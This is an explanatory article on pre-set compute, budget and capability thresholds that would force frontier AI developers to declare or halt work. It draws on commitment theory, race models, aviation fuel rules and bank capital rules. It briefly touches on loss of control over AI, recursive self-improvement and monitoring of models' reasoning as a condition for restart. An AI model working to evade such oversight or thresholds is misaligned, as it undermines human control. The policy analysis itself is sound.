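# Limits set in advance on compute, budget and risk that force AI developers to declare or stop

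## What a limit set in advance consists of

An airliner must land with a fixed amount of fuel still in its tanks, which pilots call final reserve fuel. For a jet, this is enough for about 30 minutes of flight. If the crew works out that the aircraft will land with less, the captain must declare an emergency, whatever that costs the airline.

A limit set in advance is a rule that fixes a level of a measured quantity before trouble starts and requires an organisation that reaches it to declare the fact or stop. Banks and nuclear power stations have long worked under such rules. Since 2023, companies, researchers and legislators have proposed them for developers of the most capable AI systems, whose dangers include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over the system itself. The main argument for fixing the level early is that judgement may be less reliable later,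 because a company that has already paid for a model has good reason to find its risks acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists protection against such motivated reasoning among the benefits of a limit. Binding oneself now to an action that one may later be tempted to avoid is called pre-commitment.

### Where in a model's life a limit can apply

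The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of how developers make them. The developer builds a very large computer and uses it for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of data. Later stages draw out particular abilities. Finetuning continues the training on smaller, chosen sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Pachocki stresses that the abilities that emerge from pretraining are hard to predict, so a developer learns what a model can do largely by testing it afterwards.

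Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The figure of 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, recurs in laws and bills.

A developer can use a finished model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A limit that applies only at release does not cover this internal deployment, part of which is research on the next model. If that research went far enough, it would become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work.

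### The six elements

A complete rule has six elements: the quantity measured, the limit, the margin, the trigger, the required action, and the authority to waive that action or allow a restart. Most published AI proposals have some of these elements.

**The quantity.** Fuel is easy to measure and closely tied to the danger, but AI has no quantity that is both. Koessler and colleagues describe training compute as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a less rough proxy for risk. Risk matters most but is the hardest of the three to measure. Compute is the easiest, but it is the least direct guide to risk.

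**The limit** is the level the quantity must not pass. Some industries state it as a probability. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A rule can also have more than one level. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

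**The margin** is the distance kept between the trigger and the limit to allow for growth, delay and measurement error. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave figures for its margin in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind such policies, quotes them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Anthropic would test a model at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and it aimed to set the trigger a factor of six below the ability that worried it. Suppose a model tests just below the trigger, at about one sixth of the limit. By the next test it has grown fourfold, to about two thirds of the limit. The remaining factor of 1.5 lets training continue while the testers work. Had Anthropic tested only at every eightfold increase, the same model could have passed the limit between two tests. This calculation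 holds only if ability grows smoothly with effective compute, since a sudden jump would use up the margin at once.

**The trigger** is the level at which action is required, and it can be based on a current reading or a forecast. The fuel rule uses a forecast, so the captain declares while the engines still have fuel to burn. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 used both: the company committed to strengthening its security if a model reached, or was forecast to reach, a "high" level of risk. A forecast leaves more time to act, but someone who wants to continue can skew it more easily than a current reading.

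**The required action** may be to declare, to restrict or to stop. The same OpenAI framework included a restriction and, at a higher level of risk, a stop. The company could release only models that it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that it rated "high" or lower, so a "critical" rating required it to stop development.

**Waiver and restart** terms get the least attention in most drafts. Karnofsky's primer discusses "escape clauses", which let a company drop its commitment if a rival that observes no such rule is close to building more capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drafted wording that would require the company in this case to say openly that its work was no longer safe. A limit also needs a condition for restarting, because without one a halt is either permanent or ends when someone senior becomes impatient.

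### Three quantities proposed for AI

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 sets a limit on *training compute*. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations would pause until a federal safety review is running, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A compute limit is the easiest to apply early because a developer can calculate the compute of a planned training run before it starts.

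*A budget* caps a share of a company's compute or sets a period of time. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring American developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute for external inference (running finished models for customers) and at least 25 percent for safety work whose code and results they publish. These minimums would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including training stronger models. Outside auditors with access to the company would check the shares.

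The same paper also proposes a time budget, under which a company could use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after the model finished training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress in November 2026 for a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The longest of these periods is nearly twenty times the shortest, but all three have much the same purpose, which is to give people time to examine a new model before it speeds up work on its successor.

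*A risk margin* is the distance between a model and a dangerous capability. The central idea is Karnofsky's if-then commitment, which says that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. He calls capability X the tripwire, and other authors call it a capability threshold. His example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A developer whose model can do this must release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can do neither should not deploy or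 keep the model.

It is hard to measure how close a model is to a tripwire, because nobody can run the true experiment, which would involve releasing a weapon. Testers instead give the model tasks that are plainly easier than the one they fear. If it fails them, it is probably far from the tripwire, but once it passes, the tests no longer show how far away it is. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anybody could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that does well might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no practical way left to find out, and he argues that the developer should then act as though the tripwire may have been crossed.

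A limit could apply directly to risk instead of capabilities. Lifland and colleagues give the example of requiring companies to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month, as judged by independent assessors. They regard this kind of regime as the best in principle, but concede that the subjectivity of risk assessment makes the regime vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

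### Paperwork or a halt

It is hard to judge how strict a rule is from the number alone. Under the European Union's AI Act, training compute above 10^25 FLOP marks a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk". Its provider can continue work but must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Sanders bill uses the same figure but requires work to stop. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a limit ten times higher, at 10^26, above which developers mainly had to notify and report.

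Another type of threshold falls between these and is easy to mistake for a mandatory stop. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 covers models that cost $100 million or more to train (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Reaching that sum brings a model under a law that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, but does not itself stop any work (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. It requires an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and only a federal judge in Washington could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Both bills leave it to an official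 to decide whether to stop the work, while a mandatory stop requires no such decision, a difference that matters most when stopping would be expensive.

Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because they think it is too poor a proxy for risk to justify stopping development. Capability thresholds would be the main trigger for safety measures, including a pause. They would let a limit on risk itself inform the decision but not settle it, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. That worry is reasonable, but treating the risk limit as advisory restores some of the discretion that a limit set in advance is meant to remove.

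### From company policies to calls for law

Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its own in 2024. That same year, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Karnofsky, who wrote his primer at this stage, warned that voluntary promises would not in the long run keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He thought that regulation built on tested commitments might be possible in about two years. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued that governments should force companies to keep their commitments but knew too little to write specific tripwires into law.

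The first American laws, in California, New York and Illinois, were disclosure laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic supported all three. In June 2026 Amodei explained its support by saying that rules written too early risked creating pointless compliance work while missing the real dangers, whereas disclosure would produce the evidence for better-targeted laws.

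By September, Amodei (2026) had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. That same month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

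Both men described limits in November, and the six elements show how much each had specified. Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross. He would define them by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, together with other measurements. He also outlined a restart condition under which work could go past the limit once researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he named no first limit and no date. He also did not settle how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*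 (2026).

Amodei outlined legislation eight days later. Besides the waiting period, it would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute, but would leave a qualified agency to set the thresholds and gives no values himself, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out. Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the House version of the Sanders bill, replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

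By the end of 2026 the heads of two leading developers had called for limits, but neither had put a figure on the level of capability at which work should stop. The value of such a rule depends on whether anyone can set the number well and whether a company will obey it when stopping costs money.

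## What theory says about binding oneself and choosing the number

Until 1977, according to the survey *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion seemed to economists to be better than any rule for a central bank, because a bank that was free to choose could always do what a good rule would have prescribed. By the same reasoning, a rational organisation would seem to have no reason to bind itself, because it can wait, learn more and then do whatever looks best.

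### Why the best plan may not survive

Kydland and Prescott (1977) found the flaw in this argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Their simplest example is a flood plain where the government wants no houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees, nobody sensible would move in. But everyone can see that once houses are there, the government will do better to protect them. So people build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. The government did what was best at each step and still got the outcome it wanted to avoid. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today is no longer the preferred choice when the time comes to carry it out. This article and one other won Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

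A company can fall into a similar trap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new data centre is worth $2 billion to a developer, but officials will approve it only if they believe the developer would halt work on a dangerous model. Halting would cost $1 billion, so once the data centre is running, the developer would save that money by carrying on. The officials foresee this and refuse approval, so the developer gets nothing. If it could bind itself to halt, it would get approval and end up $1 billion better off, even after bearing the cost of the halt.

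Kydland and Prescott's argument depends on what other people expect. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling instead describes someone whose own preferences have changed by the time he acts, and who would choose differently if he could decide in advance. His examples include panicking and going on spending binges. A board that approves a limit while a model is still being planned may be in the same position a year later, when the model is finished and customers are waiting.

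The people in charge may also change. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, models a government that switches at random between a farsighted type and a short-sighted one. If the short-sighted type is likely enough, a simple, well-designed rule is worth having because it restricts the short-sighted government a great deal and the farsighted one only a little. A careful chief executive has the same reason to bind a successor who may be less careful.

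Reputation can sometimes replace a rule. Stokey notes that when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and are not too impatient, a policymaker with full discretion will keep promises so that people believe the next ones. Reputation is less reliable when a developer expects to reach the dangerous level only once and could win a very large prize by going past it.

### What makes a commitment hold

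It is easy to announce a limit but hard to ensure that one would lose by abandoning it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. This makes his claim true, because the forfeit would bring his total above the $20,000 the house is worth to him.

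The weak point of the bet is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling concludes that most contractual commitments only move the negotiation to somebody else. In an AI rule, the third party is the official who can grant a waiver, and a company close to its trigger has a strong reason to ask for one. To guard against this, Schelling says, the buyer can bet with so many people that buying them all off costs too much, or with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

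A company can also pledge its reputation, but Schelling points out that this works only if outsiders can see both the promise and the outcome. A company that publishes its limit but keeps its test results secret meets only the first of these conditions.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in an emergency. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, Schelling (1984) similarly advises people trying to control themselves to use bright lines, require notice before a relapse, and permit no exceptions. He also prefers qualitative limits to quantitative ones where possible, which is hard to apply to AI because most proposed limits are a matter of degree. A numerical limit can serve as a bright line only if everyone agrees on how to measure the quantity being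 limited.

The best quantity to limit may depend on how easily outsiders can observe it. Stokey reports a result by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe on a central bank that can guide policy by either the exchange rate, which everyone can see, or money growth, which the public can only infer. If the bank can bind itself, it should choose whichever is more tightly linked to inflation, but if it can't, it should choose the exchange rate, even if that link is somewhat looser. For AI, training compute is the visible quantity, while dangerous capability is more tightly linked to harm. If the result carries over, compute limits make the most sense where developers are least able to bind themselves to their promises.

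### The case for discretion

Whoever fixes a number in advance cannot foresee every situation. A better training method might halve the compute needed for a given ability, which would make a compute limit twice as loose as intended. A new defence might make the feared ability harmless, and the limit would then only hold back useful work. Halac and Yared, writing about limits on government borrowing, argue that a fiscal constitution cannot spell out what to do after every shock, so some discretion may be best. Amador, Werning and Angeletos find in *Commitment vs Flexibility* that, in the special case of a person who faces no temptation, full flexibility is strictly better than full commitment.

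The case for a limit therefore depends on how strong the temptation is. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) studied a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public does not, but is also tempted to create surprise inflation. They found that the best compromise is to cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap. The cap should tighten as the temptation grows, until at some point the bank should have no discretion at all.

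AI developers also know more about their models than any regulator does, and they face temptation. A limit that leaves them free below it and gives them no discretion above it has the form that Athey and colleagues recommend for central banks. The comparison is loose because a central bank can bring inflation back down, while the worst AI accidents might be irreversible. This is a reason for a tighter cap than the monetary models would give.

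Waiting for better knowledge has its own risks. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in 2026 that if automated AI research brought serious risks, public pressure might push politicians into badly designed or even draconian measures, and they cite a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. They also argue that concrete thresholds could help opposing sides agree, because people who disagree about pacing AI research often disagree about how far it can be automated. Someone who doubts that AI will ever reach a given level gives up little by agreeing to act if it does, while someone who expects AI to reach that level gains a great deal from the agreement.

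### Setting the trigger

How far short of the limit should the trigger be? Suppose that the quantity doubles every *d* months, that somebody checks it every *t* months, and that a reading may be too low by a factor of up to *e*. In the worst case, a reading comes in just below the trigger, so work continues. The true value may already be *e* times the reading, and by the next check it will have grown by a further factor of 2^(t/d). If it is still to be within the limit at that point, the highest safe trigger is:

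trigger = limit / (e × 2^(t/d))

With a doubling time of four months and a check every three months, growth between checks is a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.68. If a reading may also be too low by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor is about 2.52, so the trigger belongs at about 40 percent of the limit. If a halt takes a further month to carry out, that month counts as part of *t*, and the trigger falls to 33 percent.

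The trigger falls quickly as the interval between checks grows. The table keeps the same doubling time and reading error and varies only that interval. Its last column shows how long the quantity would take to grow from the trigger to the limit if the readings were accurate.

| Time between checks | Trigger as a share of the limit | Months from trigger to limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 56% | 3.3 |
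| 3 months | 40% | 5.3 |
| 6 months | 24% | 8.3 |
| 12 months | 8% | 14.3 |

The last column is also the time the developer loses by being cautious. With quarterly checks and accurate readings, it stops more than five months before it would have reached the limit. Monthly checks would let it continue for two more months, so a developer under a mandatory stop has a selfish reason to welcome frequent inspection.

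The formula fails if growth speeds up. If AI systems began to accelerate their own development and the doubling time dropped from four months to two, the true value could reach almost 1.7 times the limit before anyone noticed, with the trigger still at 40 percent and checks every quarter.

One remedy is to check after a set amount of growth as well as on set dates. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends both in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which concerns a hypothetical US government project, along with a report whenever a model shows an ability on a prepared list. She found that OpenAI's framework called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. In the formula, that growth factor replaces 2^(t/d). With a reading error of 1.5, the triggers are 33, 17 and 11 percent of the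 limit. The middle figure matches Anthropic's 2023 margin. The triggers no longer depend on the calendar, but they work only if effective compute keeps pace with the danger.

A low trigger also stops more work that would have done no harm. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what a miss would cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a halt costs $2 billion and that passing the limit unnoticed costs society $100 billion. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of having passed the limit is above 2 percent. But halts ordered at exactly 2 percent would prove needless 49 times out of 50, and after several needless halts, few people would want to obey another.

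Having two triggers eases the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the level at which staff must report an ability well below the level at which work must pause. A false alarm at the lower level leads only to some paperwork and an awkward meeting. Pausing work is more disruptive, so it waits for stronger evidence, and by then the people who must order the pause already expect it.

### When a company would obey

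Setting the trigger well achieves nothing if the company ignores it. Consider a company that takes account only of its own losses. It will stop when:

cost of stopping < chance of detection × (penalty + lost reputation)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a halt would cost the company $2 billion, and that being caught ignoring the rule would cost it a $3 billion penalty and another $1 billion in lost reputation. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the expected loss from disobeying is $1 billion, so the company carries on. With a 60 percent chance, the expected loss is $2.4 billion, so it stops. Raising the penalty to $9 billion would make it stop even at a 25 percent chance of detection, provided it could pay that much.

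This condition leaves out the public's losses. The company would make the same decision about a model that endangered a million people as about one that endangered nobody, unless the danger changed the penalty, the reputational damage or the chance of being caught. A real company may well care about more than its own finances, in which case the condition understates its willingness to stop.

As the business grows, the condition becomes harder to meet. If the company's revenue rises tenfold, the halt might cost $20 billion, and a $3 billion penalty would not deter the company even if detection were certain. A fine set as a share of revenue tracks this growth better than a fixed sum. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and a developer that expects to win a dominant position may think it worth risking bankruptcy. Prison terms such as those in the Sanders bill avoid this limit because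 they punish individuals.

Detection is therefore the part most worth improving. A regulator that depends on the company's own report almost inevitably has a low chance of detecting that a model has passed a trigger. The employees who run the tests know first, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes channels for dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

### What rivals change

How much a company loses by stopping depends partly on what its competitors do in the meantime. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this competitive pressure, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level between zero and one. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level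 is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *h*, where *h* measures hostility. At *h* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, while at *h* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth its safety level times *h*. In return it runs a little more risk in the one case in *n* that it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals *μ*/(*hn*), which gives:

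risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(hn)

The risk is zero if *μ* is at least *hn*. When *μ* and *h* are both 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving hostility reduces the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

More competitors therefore mean more danger in this version, and also in the version where every team knows every other team's capability. But when each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win as the number of teams grows. Adding teams then makes the race safer if capability matters enough compared with risk-taking.

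When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *h*, up to a maximum of one. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the least risk when nobody knows anything about capabilities. This raises a concern about any rule that requires declarations, because rivals can learn how close they are from a public notice that a developer has reached a trigger. A confidential notice to a regulator would reveal less to rivals, but it gives up the publicity that Schelling thought a pledge of reputation needed.

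Armstrong and colleagues note that the model leaves out uncertain knowledge of capability, varying hostility between teams, and a race that unfolds gradually. It also has a single finish line, while real developers release one AI system after another and earn money along the way. It includes no regulator, penalty or option to stop. The model is therefore more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

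### The objection to stopping alone

Developers often argue that if a careful company stops, it hands the lead to a less careful one. The race model cannot settle whether this is true, because all its teams follow the same strategy. In the simplest version, a team's withdrawal only reduces the number of competitors, and going from three teams to two (with *μ* and *h* at 1) lowers the risk from 67 to 50 percent.

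Now suppose that three companies are equally likely to win but differ in how careful they are. If it won, the careful one would cause a disaster 10 percent of the time, and each of the others would do so 50 percent of the time. The overall risk is about 37 percent. If the careful company drops out and the others change nothing, the risk rises to 50 percent. Its withdrawal reduces the overall risk only if the remaining two, with one competitor fewer, become careful enough to bring their own risk below 37 percent. So the objection depends on two empirical questions: how much more careful the company that stops really is, which every company has an interest in overrating in its own case, and how strongly its rivals respond to the reduced pressure.

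Companies could also make a stop conditional on what rivals do, as in Karnofsky's escape clauses, or agree to stop together. Coordination makes the obedience condition easier to meet. If halting alone costs $2 billion, largely because customers move to competitors, halting together with those competitors might cost $0.8 billion. In the earlier example, a 25 percent chance of detection would then be enough. Armstrong and colleagues likewise thought agreements could move teams away from the race's dangerous equilibrium.

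Conditional promises can also fail. If each company waits for the others to stop first, none will stop. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies may count their competitors' expected systems as part of the existing risk, each can use the others' recklessness to justify its own. Someone outside the company therefore needs to judge whether the condition holds.

A law that binds all domestic developers solves much of this within one country, but it does not bind foreign developers. Fist and Khan recommend preparing for international cooperation, developing technology to verify what AI developers do, and extending the American lead to gain time for managing the risks. These aims conflict to some extent. A country with a longer lead loses less by pausing, but if it builds that lead by speeding up capabilities, it may use up the time it hoped to gain.

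### Three predictable side effects

Any threshold that triggers a required action gives people a reason to stay just below it. Suppose that passing 10^25 FLOP brings duties costing $20 million, and that a company has planned a training run 10 percent above that threshold. If the extra compute would add only $5 million to the model's value, the company trims the run. A company planning a run three times as large probably pays and continues. Models therefore cluster just under the threshold, leaving a gap just above it. The trigger formula's worst case is a reading just below the trigger. Once companies aim for that spot, the worst case becomes common and uses up the whole margin.

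Companies may also lower the measured risk instead of the actual risk. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, which look plausible because risk estimation is uncertain. The *e* in the formula can therefore change with a company's incentives, even if the test stays the same. If the pressure to stay under the trigger raises *e* from 1.5 to 3, a trigger set at 40 percent lets the true value reach twice the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and splitting up the estimate. For example, different people could judge each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

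A stop that people expect can speed up the work before it. Kydland and Prescott showed that expectations about future policy change what people do now. They suspected, for instance, that oil companies were already holding back investment because they expected price controls. An AI developer that expects a halt has an incentive to do the opposite and start its largest training run before the halt begins. Kydland and Prescott also suggested a two-year delay before new economic rules take effect, so that governments could not use them for short-term ends. If compute doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold during such a delay. A compute limit with that much notice would therefore need to cover training runs already under way, or cap the rate of growth until the limit takes effect.

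## How fuel, capital, reactor and software limits work

Airlines, banks, nuclear power stations and software teams all work under limits fixed in advance, and their rules specify details that most AI proposals leave open. Governments wrote the fuel, capital and reactor rules. Companies adopt the software rule, called an error budget, voluntarily, so it is the closest of the four to the policies AI developers have written.

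### Fuel

An airliner's fuel load is the sum of several amounts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1296* (2021), which has applied since October 2022, requires airlines to plan for taxi fuel, trip fuel (from take-off to landing), contingency fuel for unforeseen factors, alternate fuel to fly from the destination to another airport, and a final reserve. A jet's final reserve is enough fuel to fly for 30 minutes at holding speed, 1,500 feet above the airport. The airline adds more if it expects delays, and the captain can ask for extra.

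As an invented example, suppose a jet burns 40 kilograms of fuel a minute throughout a two-hour flight, so its trip fuel is 4,800 kilograms. Contingency fuel at 5 percent of that, one of the figures that OPSGROUP's *The New EASA Fuel Policy* (2022) gives for the earlier European rules, adds 240 kilograms. An alternate airport 30 minutes away adds 1,200, and the final reserve adds another 1,200. With 160 for taxiing, the total is 7,600 kilograms. If the flight goes to plan, the jet lands with 2,640 kilograms, enough for another 66 minutes.

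After take-off, it is the captain's job to protect the final reserve. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, introduced a three-step procedure for this in November 2012, in Annex 6 to its founding convention. IFALPA's *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel* (2012), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, reproduces the text:

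1. The captain must ask air traffic control about delays when unexpected events may mean landing at the destination with less than the final reserve plus the alternate fuel.
2. The captain must declare MINIMUM FUEL when the aircraft is committed to one airport and any change to its clearance may mean landing with less than the final reserve.
3. The captain must declare MAYDAY FUEL when the fuel predicted on landing, at the nearest airport where a safe landing is possible, is less than the final reserve.

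Now suppose headwinds have used up the contingency fuel. The jet is ten minutes from landing with 2,800 kilograms in its tanks, so it would land with 2,400, exactly the alternate fuel plus the final reserve. Other aircraft are queuing ahead of it, so the captain asks about delays. The controller expects 15 minutes, and the captain decides to wait.

Ten minutes later the tanks hold 2,400 kilograms, the minimum the jet needs to reach its alternate with the reserve intact. By staying any longer, the captain commits to the destination. The controller then adds ten minutes to the delay. The jet should now land with 1,400 kilograms, only five minutes' flying above the reserve, and the captain declares MINIMUM FUEL. Ten minutes later, the controller adds another ten minutes to the delay. The expected fuel at landing drops to 1,000 kilograms, 200 below the reserve, and the captain must declare MAYDAY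 FUEL.

At that moment the jet still has 2,000 kilograms of fuel on board, enough for 50 minutes, but the trigger depends only on the forecast. If the controllers then clear the way and the jet lands in ten minutes, it will have 1,600 kilograms left, without having used any of its reserve. The trigger and the limit are the same amount of fuel here, and the margin is the time between the forecast and the landing.

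A declaration of MINIMUM FUEL does not give an aircraft priority. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Protecting Final Reserve Fuel and The Minimum Fuel Declaration* (2023) explains that controllers must reply with the expected delay or the distance left to fly, and must report any later increase, but need not move the aircraft up the queue. The British regulator issued this notice because incident reports indicated that people often misunderstood and misused the phrase. Because the declaration doesn't change any aircraft's place in the queue, captains should be more willing to make it early. However, a captain who wrongly expects it to bring help may delay the call that would actually do so.

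According to IFALPA, declaring MAYDAY FUEL lets the crew consider closed runways and military airfields, and gives controllers more freedom in handling the aircraft. Flight Safety Australia (2018) reports that the Australian regulator wants crews to report a fuel shortage so that others can help, and does not intend the call to be grounds for prosecuting pilots or operators. A captain who expected punishment would have a reason to keep quiet and hope for a shorter landing queue.

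The rule requires a declaration because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The nearest equivalent to a mandatory stop applies on flights to isolated airports, which have no alternate within practical reach. Under the European Commission's regulation, such a flight may not continue past the point of no return unless a current assessment of weather, traffic and other conditions indicates that it can land safely at its destination.

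Airlines have some flexibility, but they must obtain it before the flight. An airline can propose its own fuel scheme if it measures the safety of its current scheme and shows that the new one would be at least as safe. The aviation authority must approve the scheme and any later change to it. The in-flight rule does not let anyone excuse a captain from making the MAYDAY call.

### Capital

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold all its assets and repaid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to act when a bank's capital runs low. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* calls this "prompt corrective action". It is meant to resolve banks' problems at the lowest long-term cost to the fund that insures deposits.

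The law divides banks into five capital categories, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Capital measures and capital categories* gives the ratios for national banks. The table shows two of these ratios. The risk-based ratio compares capital with assets weighted by risk, and the leverage ratio compares it with total assets. A bank that falls short on any one measure is undercapitalised.

| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
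|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Same |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Recovery plan, generally within 45 days; curbs on growth, acquisitions and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator may order a share sale, a merger or new directors; bonuses for senior executives need approval |
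| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | (same test) | Receiver within 90 days, unless regulators agree on something better |

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion in assets and $6 billion in capital, and its capital is the same under the leverage and tangible equity measures. Its leverage ratio of 6 percent makes it well capitalised. Losses of $2.5 billion would reduce the ratio to 3.6 percent and make the bank undercapitalised. Another $1 billion in losses would reduce it to 2.6 percent, making the bank significantly undercapitalised, and a further $0.7 billion would reduce it to 1.9 percent, making the bank critically undercapitalised. The bank would still have $1.8 billion in capital at that point. The law sets the last trigger above zero so that some capital remains to cover undiscovered losses and the cost of closing the bank.

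Within the 90-day deadline, the regulator must appoint a receiver to take over the bank or, if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees, a conservator. The FDIC runs the insurance fund, so it has an interest in limiting losses. The regulator may take a different action only if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC agrees. This permission expires after 90 days, and the regulator must then make a new determination or close the bank.

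The regulator must finally appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the calendar quarter beginning 270 days after it entered that category. The bank can avoid receivership only if it has positive net worth, has substantially kept to an approved recovery plan, is profitable or has a sustainable upward trend in earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that it is viable.

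The law commits the regulator in advance by making closure the default and requiring repeated written decisions to avoid it. Closing a bank angers its owners at once, and waiting leaves hope of a recovery, so officials are tempted to wait even when delay increases the eventual loss. The law also makes it hard for a bank to bargain for a release, which was Schelling's worry, because the bank must persuade two agencies every 90 days.

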